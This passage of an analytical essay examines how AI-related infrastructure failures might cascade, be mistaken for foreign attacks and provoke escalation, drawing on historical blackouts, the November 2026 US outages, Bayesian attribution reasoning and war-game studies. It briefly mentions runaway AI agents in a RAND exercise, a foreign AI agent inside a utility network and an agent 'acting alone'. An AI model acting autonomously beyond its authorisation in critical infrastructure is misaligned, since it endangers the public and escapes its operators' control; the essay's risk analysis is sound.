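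For almost two hours, then, people could have stopped the blackout, and for the last seven minutes only automatic equipment could have. Thapa and colleagues say that physical failures spread over hours, leaving operators time to respond, while AI-mediated failures could spread at the speed of software. But the last minutes of the 2003 blackout were already too fast for people. The bigger danger from AI is probably that it would shorten the earlier, slower stage by acting within seconds, or leave operators unaware that they needed to act during it, as FirstEnergy's silent alarms did.

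Failures cascade through computer networks in a similar way. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* summarises Microsoft's preliminary findings on an outage in November 2026 that disrupted Outlook and Teams worldwide. Microsoft's gateway servers had contained an undetected defect since July. On the day of the outage, about 14% of server capacity was already unavailable for an unrelated reason, and a routine transfer of Teams traffic added to the load. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the servers that still worked. At the worst point, more than 80% were unresponsive.

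This outage also shows why k varies. With 14% of servers missing, each remaining server has to carry about 16% more than usual. With half missing, each carries twice as much. A grid may have a low k on a mild night and a high one on a hot afternoon, and k tends to rise as a cascade uses up spare capacity. The formula is a poor guide to the size of any particular blackout, but it explains why a small loss of margin matters so much when k is already near 1.

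### Common-cause failures and models that err together

Engineers guard against failure with redundancy, such as a second alarm server. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million. But if a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands (0.1 × 1/1,000), a hundred times as often. A third channel of the same kind barely helps, because the shared cause would disable it too. If half of the failures are shared, the second channel only about halves the failure rate. FirstEnergy's backup server ran the same program as the primary server, so it did not help when that program stalled.

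Backup systems can also cause outages. In November 2026, customers of Workday, which sells personnel software, could not log in after the company tested its disaster-recovery site. According to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*, services at the backup site had unexpectedly connected to the live databases during the test.

The largest recent common-cause failure began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update file to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The file required 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. Computers crashed when they tried to read the missing value, and many crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged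 to airlines, hospitals and banks. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

None of these machines made another one crash, so measures to stop failures from spreading between machines would not have protected a customer. Sending the file to a small group of machines first would have helped. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of its software, but not with this kind of update, which it handled as routine configuration data.

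A company that supplies one model to many utilities could make the same mistake, and the result might be harder to notice. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but if an update made the model underestimate evening demand by 3% in every control room that used it, each utility might blame the errors on the weather.

So far the evidence suggests that using a second supplier's model to check the first would protect a utility less than expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions, or about one in 60. If each had been right only half the time and their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong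 on about one question in 33,000. Some of this gap must come from the questions, since a hard question or a mistake in the answer key affects every model.

Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the models' errors vary by similar amounts, averaging the three forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with two-thirds for three independent forecasts. These were older models, but there is no strong reason to expect newer ones to differ more, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

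That paper also found that two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. The companies had not publicly stated any connection between the models, so a utility that bought both would have believed it was getting independent answers.

None of this research tested models on control-room tasks. Two demand models that utilities trained on their own local data may have much less in common than two chatbots trained on the internet. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. A utility could estimate that share on its own past switching requests before deciding how much to trust the second model.

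### What relays, people and isolation would still stop

A protection relay measures current and voltage at one point on the grid. If either goes outside set limits, the relay opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second, without relying on the control room. If an AI system overloads a transformer, the relay should disconnect it before it burns out. This matters because a replacement can take more than a year to arrive.

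Relays of this kind protect equipment, though, and can leave customers worse off. In 2003 the fourth line opened without touching a tree, because its relay registered heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit. This set off the fast part of the collapse. Other relays disconnect blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls, so that the rest can keep their power. These lower k, as long as the AI system cannot change their settings. This is the most worrying part of Thapa and colleagues' example, in which the assistant's advice can lead to changes in protection settings. If a company lets one AI system both run the grid and adjust the relays, a single fault in that system can cause both control and protection to fail, when they would otherwise be independent.

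People can also keep a service safe for a while using the equipment that still works. On 13 November 2026, a flood of data destabilised the network that carries radar and radio signals for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), affecting 17 of its 22 en route control centres. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers and pilots used the remaining radar feeds and radio frequencies to bring the flights down safely, but the FAA halted departures until 8:15 that evening. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although not all because of the halt. This fallback relied on controllers who handle aircraft every day, and an operator who has let an AI system balance the grid for five years might be too out of practice to do as well.

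L3Harris, the contractor that operates the network, ended that outage by blocking a radio site in Arkansas and a radar site in Texas, as MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports. Blocking a site works on any component that is flooding a network, whether or not the component uses AI, but somebody has to find it first. The FAA also switched off the same broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, any of which might have caused the next flood. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network has no connection to the internet, which makes it harder for foreign hackers to attack but did not protect it from a router inside it.

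Engineers can design a grid to isolate it from failures in neighbouring grids. Quebec largely escaped the 2003 blackout because it exchanges electricity with its neighbours through direct-current links, which do not pass on the swings in power that bring down a connected grid.

AI might also make outages rarer. In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarms had been silent for an hour while other companies were calling about trouble. A modern assistant could plausibly have alerted the operators to this. As long as AI only gives advice, and relays and switching limits stay separate from it, it seems unlikely to raise s, the share of failures that spread, by much. The risk would be greater if one model had direct control at many companies, because a single error could use up all their spare capacity at once.

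### No confirmed case by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI system shutting down a critical service across a whole country. The nearest candidates are a series of outages in the United States in November 2026 that affected Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA).

The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on television that AI was responsible, citing an industry contact he would not name. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking*, notes that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase each gave their own explanation and that none blamed AI. Early speculation about the ground stop focused on the FAA's new AI tools, but the agency's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

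L3Harris later blamed two incompatible types of router, as Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilking*. A recent change of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The router's maker said that the device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer". Both accounts describe an ordinary fault in the set-up or compatibility of equipment, though they assign the blame differently.

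AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the other outages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays an unverified newspaper report that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the rush to fix large numbers of security flaws found by AI models had overwhelmed the systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched fixes to the outages at the NSA and banks, according to Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*.

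The evidence that a push to fix vulnerabilities caused the outages is stronger in some cases than in others. NDTV's *AI Could Cause More Tech Outages* reports that the NSA's classified network stayed down for several days after the agency installed faulty updates. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the trouble to a software release the bank had rolled out that day. The release could have contained security fixes, but neither Chase nor the official said so. The explanation does not fit the FAA's outage, since its contractor was replacing old copper wire. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*.

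The number of fixes makes the theory plausible. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix were as likely as before to break something, there would be about eight times as many breakages, and shorter testing would add more. The increase may be temporary. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini he hoped discoveries of flaws would peak and then slow as companies fixed the underlying problems.

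Even if the theory is right, these outages don't satisfy premise 1, because the AI models did what their users wanted and found real flaws, and the failures came from the repairs. A rule that made banks test the AI in their own services would not have revealed the problem, but a rule about testing updates might have.

Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that it is only a matter of time before AI causes a catastrophe comparable to Chernobyl. Hinton's expertise in how neural networks learn gives him no special knowledge of power grids, and his prediction cannot be proven wrong because it has no date.

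Gartner forecasts an AI-caused shutdown in a G20 country by 2028, although SecurityBrief UK reports no probability or method for the forecast. A national shutdown is easy to believe, since the ground stop showed that a fault in routine equipment can halt a national service in a G20 country without any AI. For AI to cause one, an AI system would need the authority to disconnect customers over a wide area, with no separate safeguard able to stop it. Operators seem to have built few such systems, and utilities buy new equipment slowly.

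A shutdown that official investigators blame mainly on misconfigured AI therefore looks less likely than not by the end of 2028. A shutdown in which AI is one of several causes is considerably more likely, if only because more of the systems that fail will contain AI. Gartner could claim that either kind of shutdown confirmed its prediction.

Its advice, which is more useful than its forecast, is that operators test configuration changes on a digital twin, a full simulation of the plant and its network, before making them on the real one. This should catch many mistakes, but not those that depend on something the simulation leaves out. Even routine work can cause an outage. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that L3Harris had done the same maintenance on the FAA's network thousands of times before the day that work stopped the country's flights.

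## How an accident can be mistaken for an attack

In November 2011, a pump burned out at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. A technician checked the control system's log and found a login from a Russian internet address, made five months earlier. A state intelligence centre reported a foreign cyberattack, and the story reached the national press. The login belonged to a contractor who had been on holiday in Russia when the utility asked him to check some data. His username was in the log beside the address, but nobody had phoned him. About two weeks after the pump failed, federal investigators said they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

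This was misattribution, which means assigning an event to the wrong cause or actor. For Premise 3 to hold, a national government would have to make the same mistake about a much larger failure.

### The same evidence in peacetime and in a crisis

Officials who investigate a blackout begin with some degree of suspicion and revise it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule describes how they should do so:

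posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of an accident, before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence after an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it after an accident.

The same discovery can leave an attack unlikely in peacetime but make it probable in a crisis. As an illustration, suppose a grid company has a blackout and investigators find a foreign intruder in its network. Assume they would always find one after a real attack, but that one in five grid companies has an intruder even without an attack. The discovery is then five times as likely if the blackout was an attack as if it was an accident. In peacetime, if the prior odds of an attack are 1:99, the discovery raises them to 5:99, or about a 5% chance. In a crisis, if the prior odds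 are 1:3, it raises them to 5:3, or about 63%.

The reasoning in this example is sound, but even if the prior of 1:3 is right, a government that retaliates at a 63% probability of attack will punish an innocent state in more than a third of such cases. To bring that probability back down to 5%, it would need further evidence that is about 32 times more likely if the failure was an accident than if it was an attack, whereas in peacetime it would need no further evidence.

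The prior is also the hardest number to defend. No state has ever blacked out another country's whole grid by cyberattack, so officials can only guess how likely such an attack is in a crisis. A frightening intelligence briefing could easily move that guess from 1:20 to 1:3.

### Intruders who are already inside

In February 2024, CISA and its partner agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a major crisis or conflict, since many of the targets had little value for ordinary espionage. China denied involvement.

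This discovery makes it more likely that a given failure is an attack, but mostly during a crisis with China. Using the access would probably reveal it, so China would have little reason to use it in calmer times. Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems* (2026) reports that FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia told Congress that Iran, Russia and North Korea also seek access to American infrastructure for possible use in a future conflict.

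But widespread intrusion also makes finding an intruder after a blackout weaker evidence of an attack. If half of all grid companies had an intruder, finding one would be only twice as likely after an attack as after an accident, and the crisis probability in the example would be 40% instead of 63%. An adviser who raises the prior because of Volt Typhoon, and then treats the discovery of Volt Typhoon in the blacked-out company as strong new evidence, is counting much the same fact twice.

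### What AI does to the evidence

When a conventional relay opens a breaker, engineers can compare the recorded current with the relay's setting to see whether it worked correctly. A large AI model is harder to check because it may give a different answer to the same input, or the supplier may have replaced it since the accident. An outdated source and a sabotaged one can also lead to the same bad advice, as with the hypothetical grid assistant. Evidence that is equally likely whether the failure was an accident or an attack has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the officials' suspicion of an attack stays at its starting level, which was 1% in peacetime and 25% in the crisis.

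Missing logs cause a similar problem. Suppose that good logs would show traces of nine attacks in ten. If investigators search them and find nothing, the crisis odds of an attack fall from 1:3 to 1:30, or from 25% to about 3%. If patchy logs would show only two attacks in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 25% to 21%. A company's statement that it has found no sign of an attack is therefore much stronger evidence when its logs are good, and a minister who hears it should ask what signs the company could have found.

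Altered logs are worse because they can mislead. According to the 2024 warning, Volt Typhoon used administrative tools already on its victims' computers and deleted selected log entries. A gap in a log might therefore suggest an intruder, even though many systems routinely overwrite old entries. Attackers can also plant evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a forged clue pointing to North Korean hackers. Researchers exposed the forgery about a month later, and the United States eventually charged Russian military intelligence officers.

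An AI system could help search whatever logs exist, and might do in an hour what takes a team several days, but it cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

### How long the facts take

Leaders usually have to say something within hours. The table sets the first suspicion in five cases against the time investigators needed.

| Event | First suspicion | Time to a reliable finding | Actual cause |
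|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile alarm, 26 September 1983 | American missile launch | Less than half an hour to establish that there was no attack; longer to find the cause | Sunlight reflected off high clouds |
| Missile at Przewodów, Poland, 15 November 2022 | Russian strike on a NATO member | Less than a day | Stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, according to Poland and NATO |
| US flight-notice outage, 11 January 2023 | Possible cyberattack | About nine days | Contract workers deleted files by mistake |
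| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | Possible cyberattack | Seven weeks for the Spanish government's report; until early 2026 for the final European one | Cascading overvoltage |
| US ground stop, 13 November 2026 | Possible cyberattack | 18 days, for a preliminary finding | Bad installation of a router |

Governments settled the two military cases faster because they monitor the sky constantly and can soon tell whether a missile has arrived. No comparable sensor exists for sabotage of a power grid or for AI agents. In at least one of the 2026 breaches, the victim announced the attack before the company that ran the agents recognized its own role.

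On the other hand, an infrastructure failure seldom forces a quick decision about retaliation. A leader who believes missiles are in flight may have ten minutes before losing the ability to respond. After a blackout, the damage has already happened, and the armed forces can still respond later because they have generators. Any urgency comes from public pressure or from fear that the outage is the start of a larger attack, and a government can resist public pressure more easily than that fear.

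### Two military alarms

The alarm of 1983 came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and at a time when Soviet leaders already feared a surprise nuclear attack. At a command centre south of Moscow, a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm.

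Petrov's reasoning fits the formula well. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so a report of only five would have been very unlikely in a real attack. It was less surprising as an error by a system he did not fully trust. Even so, he later said he had been only about half sure. It isn't clear that his superiors would have launched missiles if he had reported an attack, since they would probably have waited for ground radar to confirm it.

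Petrov's inference would be harder to repeat after a blackout. He knew roughly what a nuclear attack should look like and could see what was missing. Nobody has seen a successful cyberattack on a whole national grid, so a control-room engineer has little idea which features an attack should have that an accident would lack.

The missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów came down while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine. The Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, and later withdrew the story. President Zelensky blamed Russia. Poland summoned the Russian ambassador, raised the readiness of some military units and considered requesting formal NATO consultations.

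Poland's foreign ministry said that the missile was Russian-made, but Ukraine's air defences also used Soviet-designed missiles, so this did little to show who had fired it. The trajectory was much better evidence. President Biden said within hours that the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia. The next day, the Polish president and NATO's secretary general said that it had probably been a Ukrainian defensive missile. Ukraine did not accept this, so Poland never got an admission like the one India made two days after accidentally firing a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in March 2022.

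In this case, an attack already seemed likely, early reports were wrong, and a NATO member took some military precautions. Tracking data let the allies correct the mistake overnight. If the event had been a power cut in eastern Poland that same afternoon, they would not have had such good evidence of its cause.

### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025. That afternoon, the president of Andalusia, Juanma Moreno, said everything pointed to a cyberattack. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said his government was not ruling out any hypothesis, while the Portuguese prime minister and the president of the European Council said they saw no sign of an attack. The next day, Spain's grid operator ruled out an intrusion into its own control systems, but a judge still opened an inquiry into possible sabotage.

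The judge had some reason to do so, because a grid depends on thousands of power plants, substations and local networks that the national operator does not own, and an attacker could have entered through any of them. The Spanish government's committee later examined those systems too. In its report of 17 June, it found no evidence of a cyberattack and blamed excessive voltage.

Many power plants disconnect automatically to protect their equipment when the voltage is too high. Some of the plants that did so in April had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The collapse took seconds. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gave several interacting causes in its final report, including swings in voltage and power earlier that day, weak voltage control,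 and plants that reduced output or disconnected too quickly.

The panel knew of no earlier European blackout caused by a cascade of rising voltages. Operators more often worry about voltage falling, as it did in Ohio in 2003. A novel accident is especially easy to mistake for an attack because the experts a minister calls in the first hour can't point to a similar accident. Future accidents involving AI may well lack precedents too.

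A provincial leader jumped to the wrong conclusion, and the national government declined to follow him. But Spain was not in a confrontation with any state that might have wanted to black it out, and most customers had power again by the next morning, so the case is little evidence of how the government would have reacted if a hostile fleet had been offshore.

### The American outages of November 2026

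The United States was in a much tenser position when its air traffic network failed on 13 November 2026. It had been in conflict with Iran since February, and Hindustan Times reports that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iranian groups had been attacking American infrastructure throughout. IBTimes UK's *'An Iranian Cyber Attack'* reports that hackers had also hit water utilities in at least seven states in July, and that investigators were looking into possible Iranian links.

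The network became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern Time, and the FAA stopped departures about half an hour later. Altman and Rogoway (2026) first wrote in *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S* that it was unclear whether an internal glitch or outside action was responsible. At 4:53 p.m. they added a CNN report in which two law enforcement officials said that preliminary reports indicated no cyberattack.

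Many members of the public suspected an attack. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said his department was getting "a ton of calls" asking about terrorism (Garrison, *FAA's nationwide ground stop not 'another 9/11,' federal officials say*). He said there was no indication of an attack "as of yet" and that officials were "not ruling out anything at this point" (The Straits Times, *US Homeland Security chief says no indication planes grounded by threat*).

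Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy overstated the problem early on, writing that it affected all of the FAA's en route control centres. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports the FAA's finding that the network had received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Flooding a network with connection attempts is a common form of cyberattack, so an analyst who saw only the traffic would have had reasonable grounds to suspect one, although the maintenance under way at the Arkansas site was a better clue to the cause.

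More outages followed, and suspicion grew. On 17 November, Everett Stern, who runs a private intelligence business and once exposed money-laundering failures at the bank HSBC, published an open letter saying he believed Iran was responsible, perhaps with Russian support. He argued that five outages in five days across several industries formed a pattern. IBTimes UK notes that he offered no technical evidence.

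A cluster like this is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. If an outage large enough for the national news occurred on one weekday in three, four such weekdays in a row would occur by chance about three times a year. The ground stop was far rarer than that, but it gave reporters a reason to cover smaller failures they might otherwise have ignored. A rush to install security fixes could also have caused several accidents in the same week.

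Officials also gave weak arguments. On the first evening, President Trump said that the ground stop did not seem to be a cyberattack and that nobody was taking credit for one, according to *Trump Gives Critical Update on What Went Wrong* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. Terrorists often claim their attacks, but a state that had spent years hiding inside a network would have little reason to, so the lack of a claim barely lowers the odds that a state was responsible.

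Three days later, Mullin said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) quotes him as also relying on the absence of suspicious traffic and of "footprints" going in or out. That is better evidence, as long as the affected networks kept logs that would have shown such activity. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) points out that he did not explain how he reached 98%. With a prior of 1:99 for an attack, he would have been 99% certain there was none before looking at any evidence. Stern objected that "2 percent is not a rounding error" in national security. A 2% chance of an attack is a good reason to keep investigating, but nowhere near enough to justify retaliation.

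On 18 November, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that the outages were separate, were linked to maintenance and technical changes, and were "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports that he also thought the public was right to ask about the timing. By then, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase had said that their own outages were not cyberattacks, according to Edwards (2026), in *FAA ground stop has exposed just how vulnerable US is to sabotage*.

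FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave the fullest account of the ground stop when he testified to Congress on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. When he tried again on 13 November, he did not realize that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly, and he forced the installation through. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), Bedford said this set off a cascade on a backup copper line and "essentially, a firestorm" of signals.

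L3Harris and the device's maker still give different accounts. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports that the chief executive of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the maker's parent company, says the device isn't a router and that L3Harris had left an unnecessary feature switched on. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes the FAA's analysis as preliminary and still under evaluation. The companies disagree about who is responsible, but none of the accounts involves an attacker.

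### Governments that wait

One objection to premise 3 is that governments often withhold judgement, and these cases support it. In January 2023, an outage in the system that sends safety notices to pilots stopped departures across the United States. The White House said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. The transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, would not rule one out until he had a clearer understanding of what had happened, according to Snopes (2023). Nine days after the outage, Schaper (2023) reported in *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says* that the FAA had traced it to deleted files. No foreign government had to answer an accusation in the meantime.

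In both American ground stops, the FAA also acted without deciding who was to blame. Stopping departures was sensible whether the cause was a hacker or a bad router. Many urgent steps after an outage make sense whatever the cause, including restoring power by hand and disconnecting a suspect machine. Raising military readiness, as Poland did, is less neutral because a rival can see it and may respond.

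No national government blamed another state for the North American blackout of 2003, the Iberian blackout or the two ground stops. However, four famous events, chosen partly because people know how they ended, can't show that m, the share of spreading failures that a government misreads, is as low as one in twenty. Even if governments misread half of all such failures, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no misreadings in four cases.

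Public restraint also doesn't reliably show what officials believe. A government may deny an attack to prevent panic, or favour an explanation that suits it. Trump blamed old equipment on the first evening, before investigators had found the cause, and within days his administration raised its request for air traffic modernization from $30 billion to $50 billion. The old network was fragile, but it failed because of work done as part of the modernization.

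Waiting for an investigation may not prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. The American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, during a crisis with Spain over Cuba. The government waited for a naval court of inquiry, which took about five weeks and concluded that a mine had sunk the ship. The United States went to war with Spain in April, though the explosion was not the only cause. The court was probably wrong. A 1976 study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover found that a fire in a coal bunker had probably set off the ship's ammunition, although some later researchers still think a mine possible.

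The router failure of November 2026 is the best recent test of whether officials will mistake an accident for an attack, because they had an enemy to blame and didn't blame it. Their restraint is less reassuring than it looks, since few of them thought Iran could ground every flight in the country. *Washington Says It Wasn't An Attack*, an andmagazine commentary critical of the official reassurances, quotes Mullin's written testimony that Iranian operations had historically had "localized and minimally disruptive effects". China has more capable hackers and, according to American agencies, has already prepared to disrupt these networks. If the same failure had happened during a standoff over Taiwan, officials would have been much more likely to suspect an attack from the start, and Bedford's explanation would still have taken 18 days.

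The commentary itself focuses on the risk that the United States might not recognize a real attack. A government that has learned from a string of accidents to presume failures are accidental will sometimes be slow to respond to sabotage. For a blackout, that delay usually does less harm than a mistaken retaliation, because the government can still respond once it knows more. The exception is an attack meant to blind its forces before a larger strike, and fear of such an attack would make waiting hardest.

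## How governments respond to outages and intrusions

Premise 4 is that a government that blames a failure on another state will escalate, and e is the share of misread failures that lead to escalation. Nobody can measure e directly, because there are hardly any known cases of a national government mistaking an infrastructure accident for an attack. Studies of responses to real and hypothetical cyberattacks are a reasonable substitute, since a government that believes it is under attack should act in much the same way whether or not it is right.

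### Responses to real cyberattacks

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia, but did not widen the war it was already fighting in the Donbas. In 2017, Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with the NotPetya malware, which spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. The United States responded with sanctions nine months later and with criminal charges in 2020. Albania went further in 2022, breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran over an attack on Albanian government computer systems.

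The probability of escalation is fairly high if sanctions and broken relations count, but very low if only military action does. The best-known military response came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging heavy fire.

*What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) argues that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp" from a crisis, because they can respond without military force. For example, after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and officials told reporters that US Cyber Command had attacked Iranian military computers instead. This supports a slightly different claim from Premise 4, because it concerns a state that chose a cyber operation as its response, while Premise 4 concerns a state that thinks it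 has just suffered one.

Borghard and Lonergan (2019) come closer to explaining why victims seldom retaliate forcefully. A cyberattack needs access to the target, which can take months to gain, so a government that wants to retaliate may have no attack ready. The effects are uncertain and often limited, and an attack may reveal access that is more useful for spying. They argue that military retaliation is also unlikely because most cyber operations do too little damage to provoke it. In their later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, they add that secrecy gives leaders time to calm down, since an attacker can deny an operation the public doesn't know about.

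The arguments from limited damage and secrecy would not apply to a national blackout, which is public and does great damage. They apply much better to the shorter route, in which defenders find a foreign AI agent in a utility's network before anything has broken, because the two governments could then settle the matter privately.

### What voters would support

Leaders may also retaliate because voters expect it. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in survey experiments, published in full in 2019. In their early account for Good Authority, a political science site, almost 1,100 Americans each read about a cyberattack, airstrikes or a nuclear attack on US critical infrastructure, with consequences of varying severity. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% supported airstrikes in response to a cyberattack, 55% in response to a conventional attack and 62% in response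 to a nuclear attack.

People therefore cared about the means of attack as well as the result. Kreps and Schneider suggest that participants may have struggled to imagine a deadly cyberattack or doubted that anyone could identify the attacker. Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* explores the second possibility by studying how covertness affects support for retaliation. If doubt about the attacker does make people less willing to retaliate, a minister who names a culprit on the first evening removes one reason for public restraint.

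The 42% is still a large minority, but it is for an attack that killed thousands. Blackouts kill far fewer people. Researchers attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to the 2003 blackout. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, which covered the United States, Britain and Israel, found that only lethal cyberattacks led to strong calls for military strikes.

The financial damage from an attack may also affect how a government responds. Leal and Musgrave's *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023) used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge descriptions whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. It found that Americans favour retaliation in kind, which after an attack on the power grid would mean attacking the other country's grid. The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022) reports another of their findings,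 that participants thought billions of dollars of damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths. The 2003 blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, so a blackout could do that much damage even if nobody died.

Participants also cared less about the attacker's reason than about the attack itself. This suggests that a government may struggle to calm a rival's public by explaining that an AI agent acted alone, although the finding concerns motives for attacking and may not apply to accidents.

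People who would accept airstrikes may still prefer that the government try something milder first. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a survey of 800 people in which about 52% chose to de-escalate a crisis, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose offensive cyber operations.

### War games with a cyber threat to nuclear forces

Leaders decide in small groups and under pressure, which a survey cannot reproduce well. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game with 580 players, online and at universities, laboratories and military colleges. The players formed 115 teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. In one scenario, a neighbour of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In a second, more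 intense scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers varied what teams knew about nuclear command systems. Some had an exploit, a secret way to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The remaining teams had both or neither. If fear of a cyberattack drives states to strike first, the teams with only a vulnerability should have been the most dangerous.

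None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons. No team did so in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of all teams did, and the rate was 21% among teams with only an exploit and 11% among those with both. If the four groups were about the same size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21% and 11% could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the absence of nuclear use among the 50 or so teams without an exploit. Many players whose team had only a vulnerability thought it had made them more restrained, and some doubted that their own weapons would work.

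Overconfidence was the larger problem. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, uncertain terms, yet 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it in the second scenario. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Exploits also led to riskier plans. Nineteen teams combined a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command with other attacks on its nuclear forces.

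These results make premise 4 less likely in one respect, because a government that learns that a rival has access to its most important systems may become more careful. But some vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate by automating nuclear launches or delegating the decision to local commanders. One team authorized its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under such an order, a civilian telephone failure that cut off a base could lead to nuclear war if one commander mistook it for an attack, even if no national leader had decided to launch.

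In the first scenario, 30% of teams planned cyberattacks on civilian targets. A government in a real crisis would therefore have some reason to expect an attack on its infrastructure.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber threat more powerful than a real one is likely to be, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves. Only about 15% of players were cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts. The teams also always knew who their adversary was, so they never had to decide whether a failure was an accident, which is a more serious limitation for premise 4. RAND's exercise with the runaway agents included that decision, but RAND ran it only four times.

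### Why a severe crisis could be different

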